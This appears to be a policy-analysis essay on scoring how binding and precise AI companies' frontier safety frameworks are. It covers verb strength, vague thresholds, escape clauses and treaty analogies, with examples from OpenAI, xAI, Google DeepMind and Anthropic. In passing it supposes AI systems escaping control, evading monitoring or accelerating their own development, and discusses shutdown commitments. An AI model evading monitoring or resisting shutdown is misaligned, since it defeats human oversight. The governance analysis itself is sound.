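| Advisory group | Will strive for recommendations that disrupt little | Requests undisruptive recommendations |
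| Advisory group | Cannot "filibuster" the leadership | Refuses any attempt to block a decision |

The most important finding is that two sentences let OpenAI's leadership reject the advice that comes out of the pre-release procedure, or decide without it. Read alone, the passages on testing and safeguards seem to make that procedure mandatory, so someone who graded the testing passages one by one would miss the override.

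Stelling and colleagues looked at much the same arrangements and gave OpenAI 90 per cent for both its advisory group and its board committee, the top score on each criterion. They note that the leadership can act without the group, and gave OpenAI only 50 per cent for internal functions that can challenge management. The two studies are compatible because Stelling and colleagues scored whether a company has an advisory body, while the other study covers what happens when the chief executive ignores it, which is closer to measuring obligation.

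Some of the coding goes further than the text supports. OpenAI said it removed the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no operational role. Coggins and colleagues read this as encouragement to release models with "medium" capabilities, partly because OpenAI had already released one. "Allows" would be a safer reading than "encourages", because a framework that attaches no safeguards to a level of risk leaves the company free to release at that level without urging it to.

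The claim that the framework demands nothing depends on two different arguments. One is that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that reasoning, no voluntary document could demand anything, and neither could a printed statute. No framework could then score at the top of the scale, whatever its wording. "We will not release the model without an outside report" and "we will aim not to release the model without an outside report" would both count as requests, so the scale would fail to separate frameworks at the firm end, where the differences matter most.

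The coding doesn't follow this argument consistently either. Coggins and colleagues find that the same document "refuses" any attempt by the advisory group to block the leadership, although "refuse" is as strong a term as "demand". This could be defended on the grounds that the group's powers come from company policy, so a policy can withhold them, while the chief executive's powers come from elsewhere. But then a policy could also make demands of the group, whose members work for the company and could lose their jobs for ignoring it, yet the study codes the group's duty to recommend safeguards as a request.

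The other argument is that the framework's terms let the leadership decide whether evaluations happen at all. This is a finding about the text, and another company's framework might differ. A developer that gave an outside body a veto over releases, with no override, would get a different result. Coggins and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's framework and suggest applying the method to other policies, so nobody yet knows how well it distinguishes between companies.

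The method would work better if "demand" meant that a company could not fully comply with the document without acting. OpenAI's testing procedure would still fall short of the top score, because the chief executive could skip it and still comply with the document. A framework without that override could get the top score, whether or not any court would enforce it.

### One change of verb on five scales

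xAI's revisions make a good test for all these methods, because one passage of its framework changed mainly in its verbs. In a draft framework of February 2025, xAI (2025) described what it would do on learning of an imminent threat of serious harm, including a loss of control over its systems. It would immediately notify law enforcement, cut off the accounts involved, "temporarily fully shut down" a system that was making a catastrophe more likely, and review the event afterwards. Six months later, xAI (2025) published a final version with the same four steps, but "would" had become "may" in each of them. The company would now notify the police only if it determined that this was "warranted", and "immediately" had gone.

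Stelling and colleagues treat this as a weakening. They report that the new discretionary language lowered xAI's scores on third-party verification, external auditors, escalation procedures and information sharing. Applying the five methods' published rules to the shutdown step alone gives less agreement.

| Scale | February: "would" | August: "may" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal obligation (Abbott and colleagues) | Low, as a voluntary draft | Low, as a voluntary policy | None |
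| Enforceable wording (Horn, Mavroidis and Sapir) | Yes or no, depending on the introductory sentence | No | Complete or none |
| Verb lists (Global Governance Program) | High | Low if the coder grades "may", high if the coder grades "shut down" | Complete or none |
| Ladder (Zhu) | Near "will" | Bottom rung | Most of the ladder |
| Affordances (Coggins and colleagues) | Requests | Allows | Two steps down, to the weakest term |

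The legal scale shows no difference between the two versions because neither was a legal instrument in 2025. The verb lists give an ambiguous result because they contain neither "would" nor "may", and the manual leaves coders to place new verbs by judgement. "May" is closest in meaning to "stand ready", which is low binding. But shutting down a system is a definite action, and a coder who graded the action instead of the verb would find no difference between the versions. The ladder and the affordance terms both correctly show a large fall.

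The ladder is hard to apply to the February wording, though, because "would" isn't one of its usual rungs and suits a company describing a hypothetical emergency. The draft also covered future models that were not yet in development, so it is doubtful whether it bound xAI to anything at the time. The August version had weaker verbs, but it applied to the company's current models.

The sentence that introduces the four steps matters more than any of the steps. In the February draft, xAI said it would take steps to stop the event, "including potentially" the four listed. This committed xAI to doing something, but not to the shutdown or any other particular step. In August the introduction became "we may take steps such as the following", so xAI could do nothing about a catastrophe it knew was imminent without breaking its commitment. Coders who grade each step separately will overrate the February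 draft, record four weakenings, and miss the one clear loss, which is the commitment to act.

Other changes in the same revision strengthened xAI's commitments. In February xAI wrote that it intended to evaluate its benchmarks regularly, and in August that it "regularly evaluates" them. Zhu's ladder places the present tense at the top, so this commitment rose several rungs. Zhu counted 34 material changes between the two versions: 17 commitments that xAI weakened, removed or moved elsewhere, 10 that it strengthened and 7 that it added. Judging the whole revision by the emergency steps alone would make it look more one-sided than it was.

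One of the changes from a firm verb to "may" does not clearly weaken the commitment. In the February draft, xAI "will allow" Grok to answer weapons-related requests from some vetted and trusted users, as an exception to its safeguards. In August this became "may selectively allow". A program that counted verbs would record another lost "will", but the softer verb applies to an exception, so it leaves xAI freer to refuse these users. The revision also widened the exception by adding large enterprise customers to the examples of trusted users, a change that no scale of verbs would detect.

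xAI (2025) kept the wording of the emergency steps unchanged in its December framework. In the current version, dated June 2026, xAI (2026) uses "will" again in the introduction: the company will investigate critical incidents and imminent threats and, if necessary, act to contain them. Doing nothing would once more break its word, though "if necessary" leaves the company to judge when to act. Cutting off accounts, shutting down a system and reviewing the event are all still things it "may" do.

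xAI has replaced the step about notifying law enforcement with a promise that it "will" give the authorities a copy of its incident report when the law requires one. This moves the commitment from the bottom rung of the ladder to near the top. But the law already required those reports, so the new promise doesn't rule out anything xAI was free to do before.

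## Scoring how precise the text is

A commitment can be strong but imprecise. "We must prevent severe harm" uses the firmest possible verb, but a company and its critics could still disagree about whether a given incident broke it. Wording can give a company leeway in at least four ways, and a drafter would have to fix each one differently, but researchers often call all such wording vague and give it one score.

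### Vague, ambiguous, general and open-textured wording

A term is vague when it has borderline cases. Google DeepMind's current framework, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), sets thresholds at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of "severe harm". A cyberattack that closes one shop for an hour is not severe and one that kills a million people is, but many cases fall in between, and the framework's glossary doesn't define the term. Version 3.1 also introduced a lower tier of thresholds, for harm that is "significant but not severe". Google promises a safety case only for models that reach the higher tier, so whether a model needs one now depends on what counts as severe.

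The usual way to make a vague term more precise is to set a threshold. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A disaster that killed 500 people would exceed xAI's threshold but not OpenAI's. "Thousands" is still a little vague, but it leaves room for dispute only in cases near the threshold.

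One number is rarely enough to define a term like severity. Andrei Marmor's *The Language of Law* (2014) calls some terms extravagantly vague because they depend on several dimensions with no common scale. Severity could involve deaths, money, lost freedom or irreversible damage. Google's threshold for harmful manipulation concerns models that change people's beliefs in high-stakes settings and cause harm "at severe scale", and neither deaths nor dollars is an obvious way to measure that harm.

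Ambiguous wording has two or more distinct meanings, each of which may be clear. Naver's 2024 framework promised quarterly evaluations, and earlier ones "when performance is seen to have increased six times". This could mean that performance has grown sixfold or that it has improved on six occasions. Stelling and colleagues read it as sixfold, which is probably right, and gave Naver 90 per cent for how often it evaluates models. Naver published this version only as an English summary, so the ambiguity may come from translation. The sentence already contains a number, so the fix is to choose one meaning and state it, for example by writing "increased sixfold".

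General wording can be easy to understand but still allow a wide range of actions. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) named the kinds of information it would use to review its safeguards, such as attempted misuse, continued testing and updated models of the threats. Version 3.0 mentioned only "post-market monitoring", which covers both reading customer complaints once a year and employing a team of full-time analysts. A list of what the monitoring must include would make the commitment more precise.

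Open texture is harder to deal with. Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in *Verifiability* (1945), with the example of a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. "Gold" has no troublesome borderline cases today, but nobody could write a definition that settles every case that might turn up. Waismann thought more accurate rules could cure vagueness but not open texture. H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but its author may never have thought about electric toy cars, and so never decided whether quiet in the park matters more than children's pleasure. Hart used the term more loosely, for ordinary borderline cases as well.

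Google's framework defines an internal deployment as a release "restricted to Google employees for internal use". This clearly covers a chatbot that staff use. It is unclear whether it also covers a model that an AI agent inside Google calls, without any employee's involvement, to negotiate with a supplier, because no employee is using the model and nobody outside Google has received it. The distinction matters because, for misuse risks, Google requires its safeguards to reduce the risk to an acceptable level only before external deployment.

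Google could amend the definition to cover agents, but eventually another case would arise that the new definition didn't settle. Hart concluded that somebody has to make a fresh choice when such a case arises. The best fix is therefore to state who will choose and how often the company will review the text. Google reviews its framework at least once a year, but it leaves many decisions to an "appropriate governance function", whereas the earlier Version 2.0 named three internal councils.

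| Source of latitude | Framework wording | Dispute it allows | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | "Severe harm" | Whether 500 deaths are enough | Draw a line on each relevant dimension |
| Ambiguity | "Increased six times" | Sixfold growth or six improvements | Choose one meaning |
| Generality | "Post-market monitoring" | How much monitoring satisfies the promise | List what it must include |
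| Open texture | "Internal use" | Cases nobody had in mind | Name who decides, and review the text |

A single vagueness score puts all of these on one scale. A company that scores 4 out of 10 cannot tell from the score whether its text needs a number, a different word, a list or a committee, and two companies with the same score may be vague in entirely different ways. Open texture doesn't belong on the scale, because a coder cannot count cases that nobody has foreseen and can only record whether the text provides for them.

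### Numbers, tests, dates, definitions and lists

Coders look for visible signs of precision. Stelling and colleagues score thresholds expressed in numbers separately from those expressed in words. Eight of the twelve developers they assessed scored 10 per cent or less for numerical thresholds of danger, often because they relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (extra help to an attacker) without saying how much is meaningful. No developer scored more than 10 per cent for setting numerical targets for its safeguards, such as a rule that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to trick a model past them may succeed.

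Zhu found that developers often remove a number when they revise thresholds. Anthropic's policy once called for a full assessment when a model's effective compute, which reflects both computing power and better algorithms, had grown at least fourfold. Its 2026 revision dropped that trigger, and the nearest replacement is a risk report every three to six months. In December 2025 xAI required a model's dishonesty rate to be below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. By June 2026 it had replaced this limit with unquantified criteria for acceptable risk.

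Numbers are the easiest sign of precision to find. A coder can also look for a named test, a date or interval, a defined term, or a closed list, though any of these signs can be misleading.

| Sign | Example | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Naver's "six times" | The number has two readings |
| Named test | xAI's limit on MASK | A company could train its model to do well on that test |
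| Date or interval | Microsoft's discussion of how to improve its framework, every six months and later every twelve | Both versions are equally precise, but the later one requires less |
| Defined term | Google's "material capability increases" | The definition includes "material increases in model performance" |
| Closed list | Google's three areas of misuse | Other kinds of misuse fall outside it |

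Circular definitions are easy to miss because a framework with a long glossary looks precise. Google's framework also has a circular test for release. A model that has reached a misuse threshold poses an acceptable risk if, among other things, Google judges that its safeguards "have brought the residual risk of harm to an acceptable level". Google lists factors it will consider, such as the scale of the release and the safeguards on comparable public models, but doesn't explain how it will use them to reach a decision.

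Under Zhu's rule for open-ended lists, "including" sets the scope of a promise and "for example" only illustrates it. Scalia and Garner's treatise records a presumption that "include" introduces a non-exhaustive list. The two are compatible because an incomplete list still guarantees everything it names.

Google's version 3.1 is a good test of Zhu's rule. It describes monitoring as "including information about incidents relating to our frontier safety risk domains", which restores part of what version 3.0 removed. Under the rule, incident reports are definitely part of the monitoring. But in the same sentence Google writes that safety cases and safeguards "may be updated" as a result, so it has made the source of information more precise without promising to act on it.

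The rule can also discount useful examples if it is applied strictly. Version 2.0 introduced its list of monitoring sources with "information like", which marks them as examples, so under the rule the list guaranteed nothing and its removal should not count. Zhu still codes the removal as a weakening. This seems right, since readers could tell from the examples what sort of review Google had in mind, but a second coder who applied the rule strictly would have disagreed.

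### Vague terms in privacy policies

The most careful attempts to measure vague wording come from research on privacy policies. *A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception* (Bhatia, Breaux, Reidenberg and Norton, 2016) analysed 15 policies and sorted 40 vague terms into four groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Conditions | "As needed", "appropriate", "from time to time" |
| Generalizations | "Generally", "typically", "primarily" |
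| Modal words | "May", "might", "possibly" |
| Quantifiers | "Certain", "some", "including but not limited to" |

They then showed people pairs of statements containing different terms, or combinations of them, and asked which was vaguer. They turned the answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each statement a positive number. If statement A has the score *a* and statement B has *b*, the model predicts that people will judge A vaguer with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). For example, a statement with a score of 3 should be judged vaguer than a statement with a score of 1 in three comparisons out of four. The scores show how much vaguer one phrase is than another, as well as their order. A ladder of verbs from "must" to "may" gives only the order, so the same experiment could help measure the distances between the verbs.

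In further surveys, the researchers described data practices in more or less vague terms and asked participants whether they would share their information. Participants were less willing to share when the wording was vaguer. Reidenberg and the same colleagues then scored whole policies in *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation* (2016), using software to find the vague terms.

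The four groups do not match the four sources of latitude. "Certain" is general, and "generally" is vague about frequency. "May" usually makes an obligation weak rather than imprecise, since "we may share your address with our bank" is quite definite about what could happen. A researcher who borrowed the list for safety frameworks and also graded the verbs would penalize each "may" twice. "Including but not limited to" is also on the list as a sign of vagueness, whereas Zhu treats "including" as a guarantee. Both readings are defensible, because the phrase guarantees the named items and leaves the rest open.

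A sentence can be imprecise without containing a vague word. "We share information" leaves out what information is shared, with whom, when and why. Bhatia and Breaux studied such gaps in *Semantic Incompleteness in Privacy Policy Goals* (2018). They annotated 949 statements from 15 policies in health, finance and news, found 698 descriptions of something done with data, and recorded which of 17 kinds of detail each description supplied. In their surveys, people saw less risk when a statement gave the condition and purpose for using data.

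This approach suits commitments well because a coder can ask who will act, what they will do, when, and by what standard, and mark the details that are missing. "We conduct external testing" would pass a search for vague words, but it lacks a date, a tester and a list of models. The privacy studies measured how vague or risky statements seemed to readers, not how much they restrict a company. Researchers would still have to check whether the phrases that ordinary readers find vaguest are the ones that leave a developer the most freedom.

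### From "2x" to "historical rates"

One of Google DeepMind's thresholds concerns models that speed up AI research. If such a model leaked, whoever had it could use it to build more powerful models faster, so Google recommends strong security for it. In version 2.0, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, and AI progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" as a result.

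Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) replaced that wording less than eight months later. Under the new wording, as Zhu transcribes it, a model must have "been used" to accelerate development, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google's announcement described the threshold definitions as "sharpened". Version 3.1 has the same wording as 3.0.

Removing "2x" makes "substantially" vaguer, because that example was the only guide to how much acceleration was substantial. Zhu codes the change as a weakening and uses it to train coders. Under Zhu's rule on lists, the change might not count because "e.g." introduces an illustration, but the codebook exempts changes to examples only if they leave the rule unaltered.

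The loss of the dates may matter more. "Historical rates" is general, since it could mean the last decade, the years 2020 to 2024 or last year. Suppose the pace of AI progress rises by 40 per cent every year. It passes double the pace of a fixed starting year in the third year (1.96 times after two years, 2.74 times after three), but it is always only 1.4 times the pace of the year before. A company that moved its baseline forward each year might therefore never reach the threshold, even if progress kept accelerating indefinitely.

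Google DeepMind also dropped the word "can", a change that Zhu's notes on this threshold don't discuss. Under version 2.0, a model able to cause the acceleration would have reached the threshold before anyone used it that way. The later versions require the acceleration to have already happened. This is arguably more precise, because it is easier to observe what has happened than to judge what could happen. It is also weaker, because the threshold comes later. Google partly compensates with alert thresholds, which it sets slightly earlier to give warning.

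The old wording was not very precise either. It had a multiplier and a baseline but no unit, so the pace of AI progress could mean the growth of benchmark scores, the fall in training costs or the time between models. It also didn't specify whether Google's progress or the whole field's counted, and the current wording still doesn't. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is more complete, with a unit, a multiplier, a baseline year and a duration. Stelling and colleagues quote it as a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. "Generational" and "several" are still somewhat open to interpretation.

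Other thresholds changed in the same revision. Version 2.0 had one for models that cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks by "an order of magnitude or more", a numerical threshold that a coder searching for digits would miss. Stelling and colleagues report that version 3.0 merged version 2.0's two cyber thresholds into one vaguer definition. The current threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to help in "reference scenarios", which the framework never describes, though Google may define them exactly internally. The framework does give a baseline for "additional" harm, which it defines as harm beyond what would occur without generative AI.

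### "Where appropriate" in the Paris Call

Diplomatic texts tend to be loosely worded in a different way. On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and AI companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a declaration known as the Paris Call. The Dutch government has a copy on Government.nl, titled *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

One sentence in it commits developers to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, with no qualification. The same sentence commits them to supporting evaluation by "qualified independent evaluators", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The first "appropriate" limits when a developer must support evaluation. The second could limit this again or refer to how the evaluation takes place, so it is ambiguous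 as well as vague.

Neither phrase specifies who judges what is appropriate, so in practice the developer decides. "Proportionate to the risk" limits that discretion a little, because a company would struggle to argue that its most dangerous model needed no outside evaluation. "Consistent with existing practices" is the most definite part but probably the weakest, since a company that currently gives outsiders no access could cite that as its existing practice. A firmer version might require outside evaluation of every model above a stated level of capability, or a published reason for omitting it.

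Elsewhere in the declaration, all signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards, accompanied by "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". This sentence omits "where appropriate", so a coder who scored it alone would rate the commitment to outside evaluation as firm. But national authorities establish or recognize the standards, so the promise has little content in a country without such standards. Lawyers also commonly read a specific provision as limiting a general one, which would let the sentence containing "where appropriate" determine what developers owe.

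Zhu's rule on lists helps score the promise to install mechanisms that can shut models down. Developers must have them for operations "including during training and internal use", so both situations are definitely covered. The examples that follow are "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns", which suggests that a restriction alone might qualify as a shutdown mechanism.

A coder also needs to record which copy of a text they scored, because copies can differ. The Dutch copy and the French one, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), list verification among the areas that urgently need results. The Canadian copy, Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), omits it.

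*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. Henry Papadatos signed it for SaferAI, even though he co-wrote Stelling and colleagues' criticism of phrases like "as appropriate". His signing is consistent with that criticism, since loose wording can be necessary to get governments and competing companies to sign the same text.

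### Precise thresholds that are wrong or easy to game

A precise threshold can be a bad one. xAI's old limit specified a test, MASK, and a number, but it would have allowed a model that was dishonest in 49 per cent of cases. Its replacement is much less precise, and might be stricter or more lenient in practice. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is more precise than Google DeepMind's but harder to reach. It requires a fivefold acceleration, whereas Google DeepMind gave twofold as an example. This comparison is rough because the two thresholds trigger different responses.

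The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott argues in *Vagueness in Law* (2000) that vagueness is unavoidable in law and not necessarily a defect, and he has since argued that precise rules can be more arbitrary than vague ones. A sharp cut-off treats nearly identical cases differently and may miss the purpose of the rule. A company also knows exactly how close to it it can go. For example, a developer that must not release a model scoring above 50 per cent on a test could aim for 49. The rule "do not release a dangerously capable model" is harder to exploit in this way because it sets no exact limit.

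Precision, like bindingness in general, concerns how far the wording constrains the author, not whether the constraint is wise. Microsoft's move from six-monthly to yearly discussions did not change the precision of its commitment, but it reduced what the company must do. Keeping the two questions separate also makes it possible to criticize a company for a very precise commitment that requires very little.

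Endicott's defence of vagueness also works better for law than for safety frameworks. A vague statute can constrain people severely because a court decides what it means, and a defendant who guesses wrong loses. An AI developer usually interprets its own framework. A term like "dangerously capable" is hard to game if an independent body applies it, but a company that applies it to its own model can decide that the model doesn't qualify.

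The reply doesn't fully answer the point about gaming, though. If a developer can avoid a threshold by testing carelessly, the wording rules out less conduct than its exact number suggests. A developer that tests with poor prompts and no tools may get 49 per cent from a model capable of 80. The number binds only if the framework also specifies how hard the developer must try to bring out the model's abilities. Stelling and colleagues scored that separately, with results ranging from 90 per cent for OpenAI, which describes several methods, to zero for five other developers.

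## Scoring conditions, escape clauses and exits

A threshold has no effect until a sentence attaches a duty to it, and most frameworks do this with a condition such as "If the model crosses threshold X, we will do Y." This condition is a trigger because crossing the threshold creates the duty. Other conditions are escapes, which remove a duty that would otherwise apply, as in "unless a competitor has released a similar model". A coder who counts words like "if" and "unless" scores triggers and escapes the same way.

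Suppose one developer promises filters if a model can help make pathogens, tighter security if it can hack, and a pause if it can evade monitoring. Another promises to pause for any dangerous model unless a rival has a similar one, the delay would cost too much, or its own chief executive decides otherwise. Both commitments have three conditions, but the first developer has taken on three duties and the second almost none, because the first's conditions trigger duties and the second's excuse it from one. Abbott and colleagues' list of indicators does not separate these two kinds of condition, since it puts contingent obligations and escape clauses at the same level.

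### Telling a trigger from an escape

A good test of whether a condition is a trigger or an escape is whether the reason for the duty still holds when the condition switches the duty off. Grammar doesn't settle this, because "We will do Y if X happens, unless Z" rules out exactly the same conduct as "If X happens and Z does not, we will do Y". A developer promises safeguards because a model may be dangerous. If the model scores below the threshold, there is less reason for the safeguards, so the threshold is a trigger. If a competitor has released a similar model, the developer's own model is as capable as before, but the duty no longer applies, so the condition is an escape.

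Some clauses have a different effect from the one their wording suggests. "Unless the safeguards have passed an outside test" reads like an escape clause but is harmless, because a model with working safeguards no longer poses the problem. A coder should record "if the model is more dangerous than any already available" as a trigger with an escape inside it, because it lets the company release a very dangerous model as long as an equally dangerous one is available.

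A vague trigger also gives the company a way out, but the precision score already covers that, so a coder who records it as an escape clause penalizes the same words twice.

### How treaty scholars code flexibility

Scholars of treaties use "flexibility" for all the lawful ways a state can avoid, suspend or end its duties. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009) introduced a project of the same name, which samples at random from the agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security that states register with the United Nations. Coders answer more than 500 questions about each agreement from its text, because guessing what the negotiators "really meant" would cause endless argument. The questions on flexibility cover how long the agreement lasts, whether the parties can extend, renegotiate or amend it, how they can suspend a duty or withdraw, and which reservations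 they attached.

The sample grew from 145 agreements in 2009 to 234 in the finished study. The rates below for escape and withdrawal clauses come from *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, a chapter of the project's book (Koremenos, 2016). The rates for duration and reservations come from the book's opening chapter.

| Device | What it lets a state do | How common it is |
|---|---|---|
| Escape clause | Suspend a duty and remain a party | 19% of agreements |
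| Withdrawal clause | Leave the agreement | 70% of agreements |
| Finite duration | Let the agreement lapse on a set date | Over 80% of economic agreements, just over half of environmental ones |
| Reservation | Exclude or modify a provision on joining | 32% of human rights agreements, 1% of economic ones |

Only 13 agreements had no escape clause, withdrawal clause or time limit. An exit in a safety framework is therefore not unusual by treaty standards, and recording only whether one exists would be a poor measure of how binding the framework is. Koremenos argues that the details of these clauses matter. Some escape clauses require approval before a state can use them, and withdrawal clauses set different notice periods. Because these limits stop states from leaving whenever it suits them, Koremenos rejects the view that flexibility simply softens an agreement.

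*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) sorts the withdrawal clauses in official drafting handbooks into six types. A treaty may let a state leave at any time, only after a fixed number of years, only at set intervals, or only on a single occasion. It may also end a state's membership automatically when the state ratifies a later agreement, or not mention withdrawal at all. Most clauses require advance notice but no reasons. Arms control treaties are an exception. Under the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles, a party could leave if extraordinary events had jeopardized its "supreme interests", and it had to tell the other party what those events were. But each party judged for itself whether its interests were in jeopardy.

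States seldom withdraw from multilateral treaties. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Of the 5,416 treaties that states concluded in that period, only 191 (3.5 per cent) had lost a member. Withdrawals were still more common than most lawyers had assumed, and they have averaged one every ten days since 1975.

Helfer separates exit from breach. A state withdraws publicly, by a procedure it agreed to in advance, and remains responsible for any breach it committed before the withdrawal took effect. If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that members may not leave. A company can abandon a safety framework that has no exit clause, because it wrote the text alone and can rewrite it alone. A coder who applied the treaty rule and scored such a framework as firm would overstate how binding it is.

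### The case for letting parties out

There is a good argument that escape clauses, though they look like a weakness, let governments promise more. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) makes this argument with a formal model. Two countries trade over many periods. Both do well if both keep their barriers low, but each is tempted to raise its own. In every period an unpredictable shock, such as a sudden fall in import prices, changes how hard domestic firms press for protection. Before trade begins, the two governments bargain over the penalty that either must pay to raise its barriers temporarily without ending the agreement.

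As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose future cooperation is worth 10 to a government, and breaking the rules gains it 2 in a normal year and 12 in a year with a severe shock. If it complies, it keeps the 10. If it quits, it gets this year's gain but loses the 10. If it uses the escape clause, it gets this year's gain minus the penalty and keeps the 10.

| Penalty for the escape | Normal year | Shock year |
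|---|---|---|
| No escape available | Comply (10, against 2 for quitting) | Quit (12, against 10 for complying) |
| 0 | Escape (12, against 10 for complying) | Escape (22) |
| 4 | Comply (10, against 8 for escaping) | Escape (18, against 12 for quitting) |
| 11 | Comply (10, against 1 for escaping) | Quit (12, against 11 for escaping) |

Without an escape clause, the first severe shock ends the agreement. An escape clause with no penalty is no better, since both governments would use it every year and cooperation would soon be worth much less than 10. A moderate penalty makes the governments follow the rules in normal years and lets the agreement survive bad ones. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that governments facing uncertainty at home will want escape clauses with a real but bearable penalty, and that such clauses make agreements easier to conclude and more durable. Their model has only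 two identical countries, and it relies on an institution that can check whether a country that raised its barriers paid the penalty.

Baccini, Dür and Elsig, in *The Politics of Trade Agreement Design*, used the DESTA dataset to study 587 trade agreements signed between 1945 and 2009. They measured depth, meaning how far an agreement constrains its members, by adding up 48 provisions. For escapes, they gave one point each for suspending tariff cuts during a balance-of-payments crisis, general safeguards, duties against subsidized imports, and duties against imports sold below a fair price. They also counted "flexibility strings", which are limits on using these escapes, such as a rule that safeguards are valid only during a transition period.

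Deeper agreements had more escapes. The deepest agreements were 63 percentage points more likely than the shallowest to score the full four points for escapes. Agreements with more escapes also put more limits on their use, even after Baccini and colleagues controlled for depth. They didn't test whether depth causes flexibility or the reverse. The link between depth and escapes was weaker among democracies, which included escapes even in shallow agreements. Baccini and colleagues scored duties, escapes and limits on escapes separately, which is the most useful part of their method for a coder. DESTA's *Downloads* (2025) page still offers separate indexes for depth and flexibility.

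*Tightening or Loosening?* (Biffi and Winkler, 2026) disputes part of the theory. It examines 251 bilateral trade agreements and finds that when uncertainty jumped during negotiations, for example because of a financial crisis, the resulting agreements were deeper. It finds no consistent evidence that they were more flexible. Biffi and Winkler attribute this to companies that trade abroad, which want predictability most when the future looks bad and press governments for firm rules.

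This matters for AI because developers defend their discretion mainly by arguing that nobody knows what future models will do. Uncertainty can also be a reason for firmer promises, if the people relying on them have some influence over whoever makes them. The people who would rely on a safety framework are mostly members of the public, who have much less influence over an AI company than exporters have over a trade ministry.

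Rosendorff and Milner's argument applies only partly to frameworks. A company may well promise stricter safeguards if it knows it can suspend them in an emergency. But a government that suspends a trade concession has to compensate its partners or face equivalent retaliation, and an AI developer has no partner to compensate. Unless the framework itself includes a deterrent to suspension, the only one is possible damage to the company's reputation.

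### A checklist for exits

The treaty research suggests six questions about any exit in a framework.

| Question | Weak limit | Strong limit | Parallel in treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may invoke it? | Management alone | An outside body must approve | Escape clauses that need approval |
| On what evidence? | The company's own judgement | A published finding by someone else | Self-judged "supreme interests" (weak) |
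| With what notice? | None | Public notice months in advance | A year's notice to leave the Paris Agreement on climate, and no exit in its first three years |
| For how long? | Indefinitely | A fixed period, after which the duty returns | Safeguards valid only during a transition |
| At what cost? | None | Something the company would rather avoid | Compensation to trading partners |
| Who may amend the text? | Management, at any time | A separate body, with reasons and a delay | Renegotiation with the other parties |

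A coder should answer these questions separately for each exit, except the last, which applies to the whole document and needs only one answer. OpenAI's leadership override, for example, does well on none of the first five, although a board committee oversees its use.

Notice is the easiest exit term to overlook. If a company can amend its framework one day and release a model under the new text the next, the framework barely limits it, even if its board approved the change. The Energy Charter Treaty takes an extreme approach, protecting existing investments for twenty years after a state withdraws. A framework could take a milder one and apply any weaker rule only to models whose training begins after the company publishes the change.

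### What three developers allow themselves when rivals move

Several developers' frameworks include provisions about competitors. The table applies the checklist to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy version 2.2 (May 2025), version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, and Meta's early 2025 framework.

| Question | Anthropic: lower safeguards if a rival lacks them | Google DeepMind: risk relative to other models | Meta: "uniquely enable" |
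|---|---|---|---|
| Who? | Anthropic | Google, when it reviews a release | Meta, when it assesses the risk |
| Evidence? | A rival has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | What comparable public models can do and how well their developers protect them | Whether the harm could happen without Meta's model |
| Notice? | None required | None | None |
| Duration? | No limit | No limit | No limit |
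| Cost? | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | None | None |
| Amendment? | Board approval, with the new text published first | Google | Meta |

Anthropic's clause is the most open of the three. It applies when another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without safeguards equivalent to those Anthropic requires of itself, and so creates a serious risk for the world. Anthropic reasons that it would then add little to the risk and might lower its safeguards. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. Lowering the safeguards and saying nothing would therefore still break the policy. But the clause sets no lower limit on the safeguards and no date for restoring them. It also leaves Anthropic to judge whether a rival's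 safeguards are equivalent, which is hard to do from outside.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has an escape clause similar to Anthropic's, but with tighter limits. Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework lets the chief executive release more dangerous models, especially if other developers do so. But OpenAI commits to confirming that the risks have really changed, announcing the adjustment, checking that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keeping its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, a minimum that Anthropic's clause doesn't set.

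Google DeepMind's comparison is harder to find because it contains no "unless". Google considers the safeguards on comparable public models as only one factor in deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, so a rival's weak safeguards don't automatically release Google from its duty. But Google doesn't have to disclose when the comparison decides the outcome, and outsiders may never find out. Google was more explicit in version 2.0, where it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". A coder working sentence by sentence would record that as one weak statement, although it qualifies every promise in the document.

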